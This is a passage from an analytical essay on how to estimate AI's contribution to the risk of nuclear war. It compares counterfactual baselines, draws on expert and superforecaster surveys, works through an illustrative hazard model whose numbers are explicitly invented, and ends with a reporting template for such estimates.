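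Specialised software is easier to leave out of the baseline, since a navy could do without a program that processes sonar and keep the rest of its AI. But Pimpale's main concern is that AI will make satellites, drones and interceptors much cheaper to design. Removing that ability would also remove most of what makes AI useful in engineering, so the baseline would be close to a world with much slower AI progress.

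An analyst who only wants to describe AI's effect can simply suppose that AI is inexplicably bad at finding submarines, just as they might imagine a world without advanced AI by supposing that neural networks stopped improving. Policymakers, however, need a change that someone can bring about. There are at least two alternatives to removing an ability. Companies or governments can keep the ability but block people from using it, or they can protect its target.

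Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attacks on nuclear command networks contribute eight units of hazard in the actual world, and that five would remain if AI couldn't help the attackers. Removing AI's ability to help would then eliminate three units. Safeguards that prevented half of the AI-assisted attacks would eliminate roughly one and a half. Better defences that halved the danger from all attacks would eliminate four, more than AI contributes, because they would also stop human hackers. So an estimate of AI's share can overstate what limits on access to AI would achieve and understate the benefit of protecting command networks.

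Blocking use seems most promising against states that want nuclear weapons but can't build advanced AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage expects a period in which only the most capable models would greatly help someone who wanted to do harm. He suggests standards could extend this period. Developers of open models would have to assess how much danger each release adds. For closed models, testers might have to show that extracting a dangerous ability costs more than obtaining it some other way. But users can often retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. Blocking use would also do little to restrict China, Russia or the United States, whose armed forces can develop AI themselves.

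Governments could instead try to reassure one another. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that controls built into AI chips might support guarantees that one state's AI development won't undermine another's nuclear deterrent. Such guarantees would address the rival's fear of losing its deterrent as well as the other state's ability to undermine it, provided that the rival trusted the chips. Someone would also have to specify which computations threaten a deterrent, which is hard when the same engineering skills serve civilian and military projects.

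Protecting nuclear forces doesn't require separating one AI ability from another, and it still works after an open model has spread. The experts interviewed by Shaw and colleagues suggested large networks of small, easily replaced satellites, and fake online profiles of missile officers that would give warning when someone began targeting the real ones. Brundage thinks the United States and China would each generally prefer the other to have secure nuclear systems. But some ways of protecting weapons are dangerous. Fearon raises the possibility of a state hiding nuclear weapons inside a rival's territory, which might make its deterrent more secure, but the rival could start a war if it found them.

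Another alternative to restricting models is to fund the detection of secret weapons programmes. In Allison and Herzog's simulations, when concealment is improving quickly, making an improvement in detection two years earlier reduces the risk more than doubling the size of the improvement. But if concealment doubles every seven months, even a large investment in detection leaves 0.90 undetected attempts per decade. Allison and Herzog conclude that, in that case, restricting access to the models or reducing states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons would be more effective.

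## Getting probabilities for worlds nobody will observe

Published forecasts can give an analyst a rough value for P1, the risk of nuclear war in the actual world. They help much less with P0, the risk in a world without advanced AI, because forecasters mostly work on questions that time will settle, and nobody will observe that world. An analyst who needs P0 will usually have to ask people to estimate it, and the published work is useful partly because it shows how such questions can go wrong.

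### The 2024 survey of nuclear experts

The fullest source is the 2024 survey that Williams and colleagues carried out for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. Its main participants were 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. The experts needed at least five years' work relevant to nuclear policy, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. Both groups answered questions about possible events in the spring and about policies in the summer, and the median participant spent nine hours on the two surveys. In addition, 401 members of the public completed a shorter version. Everyone estimated the probability that, by 2045, nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within five years.

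| Group | Participants | Median | Middle half of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The experts' median is equivalent to a hazard of about 0.25% a year if spread evenly over the roughly twenty years to 2045, and the superforecasters' median to about 0.05%. A quarter of the experts put the probability for the whole period at 1% or less and another quarter put it at 18.5% or more, a wider spread than the gap between the two groups' medians.

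Nobody can yet check who is right. As an indirect test, Williams and colleagues asked participants to predict the experts' median. The third of experts who predicted it least accurately had a median forecast of 25%, compared with 0.5% for the middle third and 2% for the most accurate third. This is weak evidence against the high forecasts, because people tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone with an unusual view would probably predict the median badly.

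The survey was only in English, and very few participants came from eastern Europe or eastern Asia. Most of the experts worked in universities and think tanks. Few participants had direct experience of Russia or China, which matters because P0 depends heavily on how those countries' governments would behave without AI.

### What the survey found about AI

One policy in the survey concerned AI directly. Before 2027, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France would jointly write a framework for assessing the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, then agree not to use the applications they judged high-risk. They could keep using lower-risk AI. The median expert thought this would multiply the risk of catastrophe by 0.8, and the median superforecaster by 0.93. Several other questions covered changes AI might cause or agreements that might restrict it.

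| Policy or event | Chance of it happening: experts, superforecasters | Relative risk: experts | Relative risk: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five states restrict high-risk AI in nuclear command and control | 20%, 9% | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Every declared nuclear state says humans will control launches | 37.5%, 6% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| States agree not to attack one another's nuclear command systems with cyberweapons | 20%, 22% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
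| Better detection makes missile submarines significantly less reliable for retaliation | 25%, 20% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nuclear and conventional systems become more intertwined | 60%, 50% | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nuclear systems become more vulnerable to non-nuclear threats | 60%, 50% | 1.0 | 1.1 |

*Medians from Williams and colleagues. Apart from the AI policy in the first row, the questions ask about events by 2030.*

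If the world with the AI policy is the baseline, relative risks of 0.8 and 0.93 correspond to shares of 20% and 7%. These are the survey's closest figures to an AI share of nuclear risk, but they don't measure the effect of removing AI from nuclear command, because the policy covers only five of the nine nuclear-armed states and bans only the uses those states consider dangerous. Protective uses could continue, so the share might well be larger than it would be for a complete ban.

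Another reason to be cautious about the 20% is that some participants may have given any sensible-sounding policy a reduction of 10% or 20%. The experts' medians for the survey's six general policies all fell between 0.75 and 0.91, even though the policies ranged from a test-ban treaty to ending the American president's sole authority to launch. It would be surprising if such different measures had such similar effects.

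Both groups' medians showed no change for human control, which fits the earlier argument that such promises remove little risk. The groups disagreed much more about whether the statement would be made. It needed all eight states that acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and the count by Jensen and colleagues suggests that only North Korea is still missing.

More detectable submarines also made little difference. The survey's main text lists this among the events that left the median forecast unchanged, while its appendix gives the experts a median of 1.1. The main text probably pools the two groups. An analyst can turn such an answer into a share. Let p be the chance of the event and r the factor by which learning of it would multiply the forecast. The forecasts with and without the event must average out to the overall forecast, so the forecast without it is P1(1 − pr)/(1 − p), and

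$$\text{share} = \frac{p(r-1)}{1-p}.$$

The experts' medians were a 25% chance of more detectable submarines and a relative risk of 1.1, which would make such submarines account for about 3% of the risk. For a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030, the medians were 25% and 2.3, which works out at 43%. These calculations combine medians that may come from different people, and the submarine question did not separate AI from other improvements in detection. They also assume that a change in someone's forecast measures the event's causal effect.

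### Learning that AI is slow and making it slow

Williams and colleagues warn against this for the questions about events, using the example of an arms control agreement. A participant who learned of one might lower their forecast because it showed that relations had improved, even while believing that the agreement itself would change nothing.

The same problem could reverse the sign of AI's share. Suppose AI progress could be fast or slow, and a war over Taiwan would probably slow it by destroying chip factories. The table describes 1,000 equally likely futures.

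| Future | Number of futures | Number with a nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan war, slow AI | 80 | 16 |
| Taiwan war, fast AI | 20 | 5 |
| No Taiwan war, slow AI | 100 | 3 |
| No Taiwan war, fast AI | 800 | 32 |

*All values invented.*

In this example, slow AI is safer whether or not there is a Taiwan war. The risk of nuclear war is 20% rather than 25% with a Taiwan war, and 3% rather than 4% without one. But 19 of the 180 futures with slow AI (10.6%) include a nuclear war, compared with 5.6% of all futures. Someone who learned only that AI had turned out slow should raise their forecast of nuclear war, because a Taiwan war would have become much more likely.

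If AI were slowed in every future and nothing else changed, nuclear war would occur in 20% of the 100 futures with a Taiwan war and 3% of the other 900. That makes 47 nuclear wars, a risk of 4.7%, and AI's share would be about 16%. An analyst who used the conditional forecast of 10.6% as P0 would report a share of about −90%. If slow AI usually resulted from good relations between governments, the conditional forecast would instead make AI look more dangerous than it is.

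For the policy questions, Williams and colleagues told participants to consider only what each policy would cause. Some still mentioned what an AI agreement would reveal, so a clear instruction evidently isn't always enough. One wrote that states' willingness to work towards it was "a major positive" and a sign of shared interest in avoiding a crisis. The 0.8 may therefore overstate the policy's effect. The survey also had no question about the risk in a world without AI, so its 5% and 1% are possible values for P1 with no matching P0.

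### Smaller forecasts

Other published forecasts cover parts of the problem. Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, asked a team of forecasters with excellent records on Metaculus, a forecasting website, whether states would build neural networks into nuclear command and control before 2028. To count, a network had to be essential to a task such as choosing targets or removing noise from signals, though older systems could check its output. The median forecasts were 20% for the United States and 15% for China.

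These figures are the chance that a state adopts the technology and the public learns of it by 2038. One forecaster gave a 60% chance of American adoption and a 35% chance that it would become public, which multiply to 21%. For China, the same person gave 70% and 15%, or about 11%. So a low figure may reflect secrecy, and an analyst who used 20% as the chance of American adoption would probably underestimate it. The forecasts also date from two months before ChatGPT's release, and they don't include an estimate of how adoption would affect the risk of war.

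Metaculus also has questions about the period after AGI, including *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024). In late October 2025, 34 forecasters gave a 30% chance of "yes". But deterrence could end without a nuclear war, because a state that could safely disarm its rivals might get what it wanted by threatening them.

Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* is closer to the outcome an analyst needs, although a world war might not be nuclear. Its forecast was 10% in November 2024, from 36 people, and 8% about a year later. Neither figure has a matching forecast for the same five years without AGI, and AGI's share of the risk can't be calculated without one. To use invented figures, AGI would account for half of the 8% if the chance of a world war without it were 4%, but only an eighth if that chance were 7%.

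The May 2023 forum essay *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* comes closest to dividing up AI's risks. It estimates the chance of an AGI-related existential catastrophe at about 12% if AGI arrives by 2070, and assigns about 6 of those 12 percentage points to causes other than humans losing control of an AI system. These include nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely.

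The calculation starts with Metaculus forecasts of a 38% chance that a catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 46% chance that AI is responsible if one happens. These multiply to about 17%. The essay then divides this by a 65% chance of AGI by 2070 to get a 26% chance of an AI catastrophe if AGI arrives by then, which assumes that no AI catastrophe happens in worlds where AGI comes later. It uses its writers' own estimates to split the 26% between loss of control and other causes, and between catastrophes humanity recovers from and those it doesn't.

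The six points can't be used as an estimate of AI's contribution to nuclear war risk. The essay doesn't separate nuclear war from pandemics in its results, and it counts a nuclear war as loss of control if a misaligned AI helped cause it. It also counts catastrophes in which AI plays a part without subtracting those that AI would prevent. The inputs are single guesses with no ranges, as the writers acknowledge.

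### Asking the same people about both worlds

An analyst can get a more useful estimate by asking a group of forecasters about P1 and P0 together. The first step is to write the baseline as a one-page scenario that specifies which AI is missing, from what date and why, what has replaced it, and what governments know about this. Unless the purpose is to assess a particular policy, the reason for the absence should be a technical obstacle that affects every country equally.

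The Carnegie Endowment's pilot study is a good precedent for the format. Carnegie held three workshops in 2024 on possible crises between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Before each workshop, participants received four one-page crisis scenarios set in 2029 and a common set of assumptions about military forces and policies. The organisers left out some facts, including which party governed the United States, and told participants to allow for that uncertainty in their estimates. A baseline scenario should also leave such facts open, because fixing the winner of every election to 2050 would produce an estimate for one very unlikely history.

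Each participant should then estimate the risk in both worlds, for the same outcome and period. Taking the two estimates from different people can produce a meaningless share. If an analyst took P1 from the median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues and P0 from the median superforecaster, the share would be 80%, even though both groups were forecasting the same world. Suppose instead that three people each estimate both risks and answer 1% and 0.8%, 5% and 4%, and 20% and 16% (invented figures). Their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of twenty, but each pair implies that AI accounts for a fifth of it.

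The analyst should calculate each person's share before taking a median, because combining medians can give a different result. Combining the survey's median forecast of 5% with its median relative risk of 0.8 gives a one-percentage-point reduction in risk from the AI policy, but the experts' median reduction was half a point. Participants should also say how much AI they assumed in P1, to avoid counting it twice. Half of them could estimate the baseline first, in case people's second estimate stays too close to their first.

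Participants then go through the pathways, such as a false alarm, a conventional war that escalates, or a state's fear of losing its weapons. For each pathway in each world, they estimate the chance of a crisis, the chance that it leads to nuclear use and, if the outcome requires it, the chance of further escalation. The Carnegie workshops broke escalation into steps like this. Their participants wrote down estimates, discussed their reasons without revealing the numbers, and could then revise them. This let them share knowledge without just copying the most confident person.

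Estimating a long list of pathways takes a lot of time, so the analyst has to choose among them. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a method for choosing, using the risk of human extinction from AI. The team interviewed 24 people about events that would greatly change their forecasts, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated the chance of each event, and the risk of extinction if it happened and if it didn't. A question scored well if its answer was likely to change their forecasts a lot, so a dramatic but almost impossible event scored badly.

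Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting websites. The method could help identify which nuclear pathways deserve a detailed question, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain because there were only eight forecasters. The method measures what people would learn from an event, so the analyst has to ask separately what AI causes.

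### Checking the answers and reporting a range

Even careful participants give answers that can't all be true. Williams and colleagues discarded at least one forecast from 50 of their 151 participants, although the discarded forecasts were under 5% of those they analysed. A typical mistake was to say that the risk would be higher than the overall forecast whether or not an event happened. Suppose someone forecasts a 5% risk overall, a 25% chance of an event, and a 10% risk if it happens. Their forecast if it doesn't happen has to be about 3.3%.

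This averaging rule applies to conditional forecasts, but not to P0 when P0 is the risk after an imagined change. In the Taiwan example, slowing AI in every future gives a risk of 4.7%, and making it fast in every future gives 6.1%. Weighting these by the 18% and 82% chances of slow and fast AI gives about 5.8%, not the actual 5.6%, so forcing the answers to agree would introduce an error.

Other checks apply to both worlds. The risk can't fall when the period gets longer, and a nuclear catastrophe can't be more likely than nuclear use of any kind. The pathway risks should add up to the total if each war is counted under only one pathway and there is a category for everything else. Suppose someone puts the total risk at 6% with AI and 4% without it, but their pathways add up to 6% and 5% (invented figures). AI's share is a third based on the totals, but a sixth based on the pathways. The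 analyst should show them the conflict and let them decide which answer to change. Someone who gives a negative share should be able to say how AI reduces the risk.

The result should include the range of individual shares as well as the median. For the AI policy in the 2024 survey, the middle half of the experts' relative risks ran from 0.6 to 0.96, or shares of 4% to 40%. The corresponding shares for superforecasters were 2% to 17%. Reporting only 20% would hide most of this disagreement.

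Even a wide range measures only how much the participants disagree, and they could all be wrong in the same direction. The range might also be very wide. The Carnegie study found extraordinary uncertainty about escalation, even though its participants had all read the same scenarios. It also describes a March 2022 exercise in which eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest estimate was about four million times the lowest.

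### A model question for each baseline

Each question can begin the same way: "What is the probability that, from the start of 2027 to the end of 2050, nuclear weapons used in a war between states will kill more than 1,000 people?" Participants answer for the world they expect, then for a world that differs as follows.

| Baseline | Supposition |
|---|---|
| No advanced AI | Neural networks stopped improving soon after 2012 for technical reasons that governments understood. Armed forces developed other software instead. There was no nuclear war before 2027. |
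| Slower AI | From 2027, AI everywhere advances half as fast as you expect, because progress turns out to be technically harder. No treaty, war or regulation caused the slowdown. |
| No AI in nuclear command and control | From 2027, no nuclear-armed state uses machine learning in early warning, nuclear planning or launch systems, and each can see that the others don't. Other uses of AI continue as you expect. |
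| No AI help in finding submarines | AI develops as you expect, but never makes submarines easier to find than they were in 2026. Governments know this. |

People asked to imagine a world without advanced AI may remove only AI's dangers. Asking them to describe one way a nuclear war could start in that world should help. They need to do the same for the actual world, because describing a war in detail can make it seem more likely, which would bias the comparison if they did it for only one world.

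People asked to suppose that AI develops more slowly may still treat the slowdown as evidence about politics, despite the last sentence of the supposition. The analyst should also ask for the risk up to 2060, so that the estimate includes dangers that slower AI only postpones.

Participants might lower P0 because they imagine that nine rival states would get on better if they had all given up the same technology. The scenario should therefore state that relations between the states are otherwise as participants expect. If the purpose is to assess a treaty, the scenario should describe the treaty and let participants include any trust it creates, but not the goodwill that made it possible. Participants may also forget that the ban removes AI's help in recognising false alarms.

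The effect of a single capability may be so small that participants don't bother to change their answer. Many of the medians in the 2024 survey were exactly 1.0, which could mean no effect or a very small one. Asking how many of 10,000 futures would include a nuclear war makes small differences easier to express. Participants may also disagree about whether governments would still fear for their submarines if AI couldn't find them. The analyst can ask the question twice, once with governments knowing that AI can't find submarines and once with them believing that it might. The difference between the two answers is an estimate of how much of the risk comes from fear alone.

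## One calculation under every baseline, and the decision each one informs

Suppose forecasters have answered questions like these for each pathway, and an analyst has settled on one set of estimates from their answers. The analyst can then calculate AI's share under every baseline from the same estimates, so any difference between the shares comes from the choice of baseline. The example below does this with invented numbers.

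A simple model can show which assumptions matter even if nobody trusts its totals. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) uses models this way to study how conflicts between smaller powers might escalate into great-power war. It gives no figures for the risk of losing control of AI, because the mechanisms are too speculative and numbers would suggest false precision. Some of the figures below are about as speculative, so how they change matters more than their size.

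### The model

The outcome is that nuclear weapons used in a war between states kill more than 1,000 people between the start of 2027 and the end of 2050. One unit is a cumulative hazard of 0.001. The actual world has 60 units, a hazard of 0.06, or a probability of about 5.8%.

| Source of hazard | Units |
|---|---|
| Everything that would remain without advanced AI | 40 |
| Racing to develop AI, and the shifts of power that result | +10 |
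| AI in nuclear command, and in military advice that reaches leaders deciding on nuclear use | +7 |
| AI that helps find and destroy nuclear weapons (counterforce) | +5 |
| Cyberattack and deception with AI from outside the military | +4 |
| Wars that AI prevents, for instance through better warning | −6 |
| Actual world | 60 |

*All values invented.*

AI's dangers add 26 units and its protections remove 6, so AI adds a net 20. The 40 units include the risk from older software and anything else that would replace AI, so the AI rows count only what AI adds beyond its substitutes. Those rows also count only AI's effects from 2027 onward, and the 40 units include the effects of whatever AI had already done to arsenals and doctrines by then.

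Without advanced AI, all the AI rows disappear and 40 units remain. The share is (60 − 40)/60, or 33%.

In the slower world, every AI effect is half as large, which leaves 13 units of danger and 3 of protection. The hazard is 40 + 13 − 3 = 50, and the share is 17%. This assumes that the slowdown reduces the danger rather than postponing it until after 2050. Halving the command row along with the racing row is reasonable because Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage the automation of nuclear decisions as well as fears about the balance of power. They add that automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind, so if only one side slows down, the model adds 4 units for the widening gap. That raises the hazard to 54 and lowers the share to 10%.

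Keeping AI out of all military use removes the 7 units of hazard from command and the 5 from counterforce. It also removes half of the racing hazard, another 5 units, because governments no longer face each other's AI weapons but still worry about falling behind in civilian AI. Armed forces lose 4 of the 6 units of protection that AI provides. That leaves 60 − 7 − 5 − 5 + 4 = 47 units, so AI's share is 22%. If the ban covers only nuclear command and the advice that reaches leaders, it removes 7 units of hazard and 3 of protection, so 56 units remain and AI's share is 7%.

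If AI can't help with counterforce, the 5 units from that row disappear, along with 3 from racing, because part of the rivalry comes from fear of a disarming strike. That leaves a hazard of 52 and a share of 13%. Removing AI's help with cyberattack and deception from outside the military takes away 4 units.

| Baseline | Change from the actual world | Hazard | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | −26 + 6 | 40 | 33% |
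| Slower AI everywhere | −13 + 3 | 50 | 17% |
| Slower AI on one side only | −13 + 3 + 4 | 54 | 10% |
| No AI in any military use | −17 + 4 | 47 | 22% |
| No AI in nuclear command | −7 + 3 | 56 | 7% |
| No AI help with counterforce | −8 | 52 | 13% |
| No AI help with outside cyberattack and deception | −4 | 56 | 7% |

*All values invented.*

The least certain estimate is probably how much of the racing hazard each baseline removes. If banning military AI left the race untouched, AI's share of the risk under that baseline would be 13% instead of 22%. If the ban ended the race, the share would be 30%. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* recommends prioritizing any variable that appears in several pathways, other things being equal. By that standard, an analyst using this model should study racing before refining the estimate for cyberattacks.

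### Two shares of 7%

Two baselines in the table give the same share but support different policies. The result for nuclear command is a reason to change what armed forces buy and how they test it, since safeguards on a commercial chatbot wouldn't fix a faulty early-warning system. The result for outside attacks is a reason to put safeguards on civilian models and to protect the networks and people that attackers would target. Those attackers could include criminal hackers, whom an agreement between armed forces wouldn't stop.

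The largest risk reduction that policy could achieve also differs between nuclear command and outside attacks. In nuclear command, AI adds 7 units of danger and takes away 3 through protection, leaving a net 4. A policy that removed the danger and kept the protection would therefore reduce the risk by 7 units, or 12% of the total. The Arms Control Association proposes that military officials report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and that independent auditors check whether they follow best practice. Measures like these could reduce the danger without giving up useful warning software. For outside attacks, the model includes no protection from AI, so ending AI's help to attackers would reduce the risk by at most 4 units.

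### If AI prevents more wars

Now suppose AI's protective effect is 28 units instead of 6, and everything else stays the same. The actual world's hazard falls to 40 + 26 − 28 = 38. Without advanced AI it is still 40, so the share is (38 − 40)/38, or −5%. The 28-unit assumption is optimistic, since AI would have to prevent more than four in ten of the wars that would otherwise happen. The share turns negative when the protective effect exceeds 26 units.

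AI's dangers still add 26 units in this version. Removing AI's help with counterforce would still lower the hazard by 8, which is now 21% of the total rather than 13%. But if half of AI's protection still depends on its use in nuclear command, banning it there would remove 7 units of danger and 14 of protection, raising the hazard from 38 to 45. The same ban would have lowered the hazard in the original model. Someone deciding about restraint in nuclear command therefore needs a good estimate of AI's protective effects, while someone trying to prevent AI-assisted counterforce may hardly need one.

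### Which baseline fits which decision

A foundation dividing money between causes could start with the no-AI share, but it shouldn't fund the cause with the largest share on that basis alone. In *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, Levine (2007) makes the same point about health risks. Before giving priority to the risk with the larger fraction, policymakers need to know what interventions exist, what their side effects are, and whether they can change one risk factor without changing others. Toby Ord adds in the interview with 80,000 Hours that a very large risk factor can still be a poor target, because almost everything affects it and any one project makes little difference. Racing, the largest AI danger in the model, could be like this, since trade disputes, elections and competition between companies all influence it.

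The two rows for slower progress are the relevant ones for decisions about the pace of AI. Someone proposing a worldwide agreement would use the 17%, while someone proposing controls on one country's chips should start from the 10%. Neither figure is enough to decide whether to slow down, because an estimate of nuclear war risk leaves out most of the danger of losing human control over AI. Rendall and colleagues count that as a separate danger of racing, alongside war and being overtaken by a rival.

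Decisions about military restraint need a baseline that matches what governments would agree to. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that both sides had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The 22% doesn't fit this agreement, because armed forces could keep every AI system they have as long as a person takes part in the decision.

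The agreement may also change little in nuclear operations. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* notes that the Trump administration had already promised in May 2026 to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for nuclear use. An analyst would have to estimate how much of the hazard comes from systems that would act without a person if there were no new agreement. That amount could well be under one unit.

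According to the United Nations, the General Assembly's resolution of December 2025 demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, so it didn't ask states to remove AI. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state abstained or voted against it. The 7% for the nuclear-command baseline therefore applies to a much stricter measure than one these states have already declined to support.

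To assess a safeguard on a particular capability, the analyst should use that capability's row and estimate how much of its risk the safeguard would prevent. If safeguards stopped half of the outside attacks that use AI, they would remove 2 units, or 3% of the risk. A safeguard on counterforce that rivals couldn't verify might remove the 5 units that come from the capability itself, but not the 3 that come from fear of it.

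### Why a large share doesn't settle the remedy

Even if AI accounted for a third of the risk, AI policy might not be the best way to reduce it. A measure aimed at nuclear forces or at crises between governments can lower the whole 60 units, whatever their source. Many current dangers don't depend much on AI. Perry World House lists several, including North Korea's continued work on delivery systems and the brief India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025, in which Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan.

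Some nuclear measures would also reduce the danger from AI. The Arms Control Association suggests that states move away from plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. A government that doesn't plan to retaliate within minutes has more time to discover that a warning is false, whether it came from AI or an older system. Suppose such a change cost $400 million and cut the total hazard by 15%, or 9 units, while removing AI from nuclear command cost $300 million and cut it by 4 units. The nuclear measure would cost about $44 million per unit and the AI measure $75 million. These figures are invented too, but the comparison doesn't use AI's share.

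In the survey by Williams and colleagues, participants estimated how much $500 million for a non-profit organisation would raise each policy's chance of adoption. The experts' median estimate rose from 20% to 30% for the agreement on high-risk AI in nuclear command, and from 15% to 30% for "failsafe reviews", in which each state looks for ways its own systems could cause accidental nuclear use. The median expert thought either policy would cut the risk by a fifth, so the money would buy an expected reduction of about 2% through the AI agreement or 3% through the reviews. This is only weak evidence that the reviews are better value, because the calculation is rough and the money covers persuading governments, not running the policies afterwards.

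The best argument for AI policy is that governments might adopt it. Perry World House thinks there may be more potential for agreements on AI in the nuclear domain than for other nuclear or AI agreements. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, even after its chair cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, and France announced plans for a larger arsenal. Perry World House also argues that agreements can keep up with AI because armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement made now would apply to capabilities that stay in flux for years rather than months.

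The chance of adoption could easily reverse the earlier comparison. If the nuclear measure had a 10% chance of adoption and the AI measure had a 30% chance, their expected savings would be 0.9 and 1.2 units. But the diplomatic stalemate matters less for measures that a state can take alone, which include most of a failsafe review.

### Errors in reading a share

The most common mistake is probably to quote the no-AI share as the risk that AI policy could avoid. This usually overstates the avoidable risk. In the original model, the no-AI share is 33%, but the most sweeping of the other baselines removes only 22%. When the share is negative, as in the −5% case, the mistake understates the avoidable risk.

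If analysts use different kinds of baseline for two causes, they exaggerate the relative importance of the one whose baseline removes more of it. Suppose that missile defence accounts for 20% of the risk compared with a world that has none, but 5% compared with a world that only stops building more, for example by cancelling America's planned Golden Dome. Comparing AI's 33% with the 5% makes AI look almost seven times as important as missile defence. If both are removed completely, AI is less than twice as important.

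A broad definition can have a similar effect. Levine's extreme example is treating age over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer, so that age accounts for 100% of cases while explaining nothing. Counting all automation as AI might inflate AI's share too, though less predictably, because some automation prevents wars.

A foundation would count some risk twice if it added the risk of nuclear war, 60 units, to a figure for AI catastrophes that already includes the 20 units of nuclear risk that AI adds on balance. The sum would contain 80 units of nuclear risk, a third too many. Ord treats risks and risk factors as two ways of dividing the same total, so adding part of one division to part of the other can count the overlap twice. The foundation should subtract the 20 units from one of the two figures before adding them.

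When the baseline is unstated, readers supply their own, so the resulting error has no predictable direction. Someone who reads "AI accounts for 33% of nuclear war risk" and assumes the comparison is with a world without military AI will put military AI's share at 33% instead of 22%. Someone who assumes the comparison is with a ban on AI in nuclear command will overestimate the share that such a ban would remove by a factor of five.

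### A short reporting template

Health researchers have had a similar problem with estimates that readers can't interpret or compare. Stevens, Alkema and colleagues (2016), in *Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting*, list 18 things authors should report, including their funding, their data, which kinds of uncertainty they accounted for, and why a new estimate differs from an earlier one. They stress that following the list gives informed readers what they need to judge a study but doesn't make the study good.

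The list covers estimates of how many deaths a factor such as smoking causes, but it has no separate item for the comparison world. A template for AI's share of nuclear risk needs that item. It should also name the decision the estimate informs, because Levine thinks people who publish attributable fractions have a duty to explain how those fractions are useful to policymakers. The entries below are for the nuclear-command baseline in the original model.

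| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether nuclear-armed states should keep machine learning out of nuclear command |
| Outcome and period | Nuclear weapons used in a war between states kill more than 1,000 people, 2027–2050 |
| What counts as AI | Systems that learn from data; rule-based software stays |
| Baseline | From 2027, no nuclear-armed state uses AI in nuclear command or in advice that reaches leaders deciding on nuclear use, and each can see that the others comply |
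| What replaces AI | Older software and more analysts |
| Hazard in each world | 60 thousandths in the actual world, 56 in the baseline |
| Source of the estimates | Invented; in a real study, the same people's estimates for both worlds, with the AI effects they assumed |
| Difference and share | 4 thousandths, or 7% |
| Range | 2% to 10%, if the protection lost is between 6 units and 1 |
| Uncertainty left out | The size of the total risk, and interactions between pathways |
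| Change from earlier estimates | None published; otherwise, whether the evidence or the baseline changed |
| Funding | Who paid for the estimate |
| Unsuitable uses | Judging promises of human control, limits on conventional targeting, or the pace of AI |
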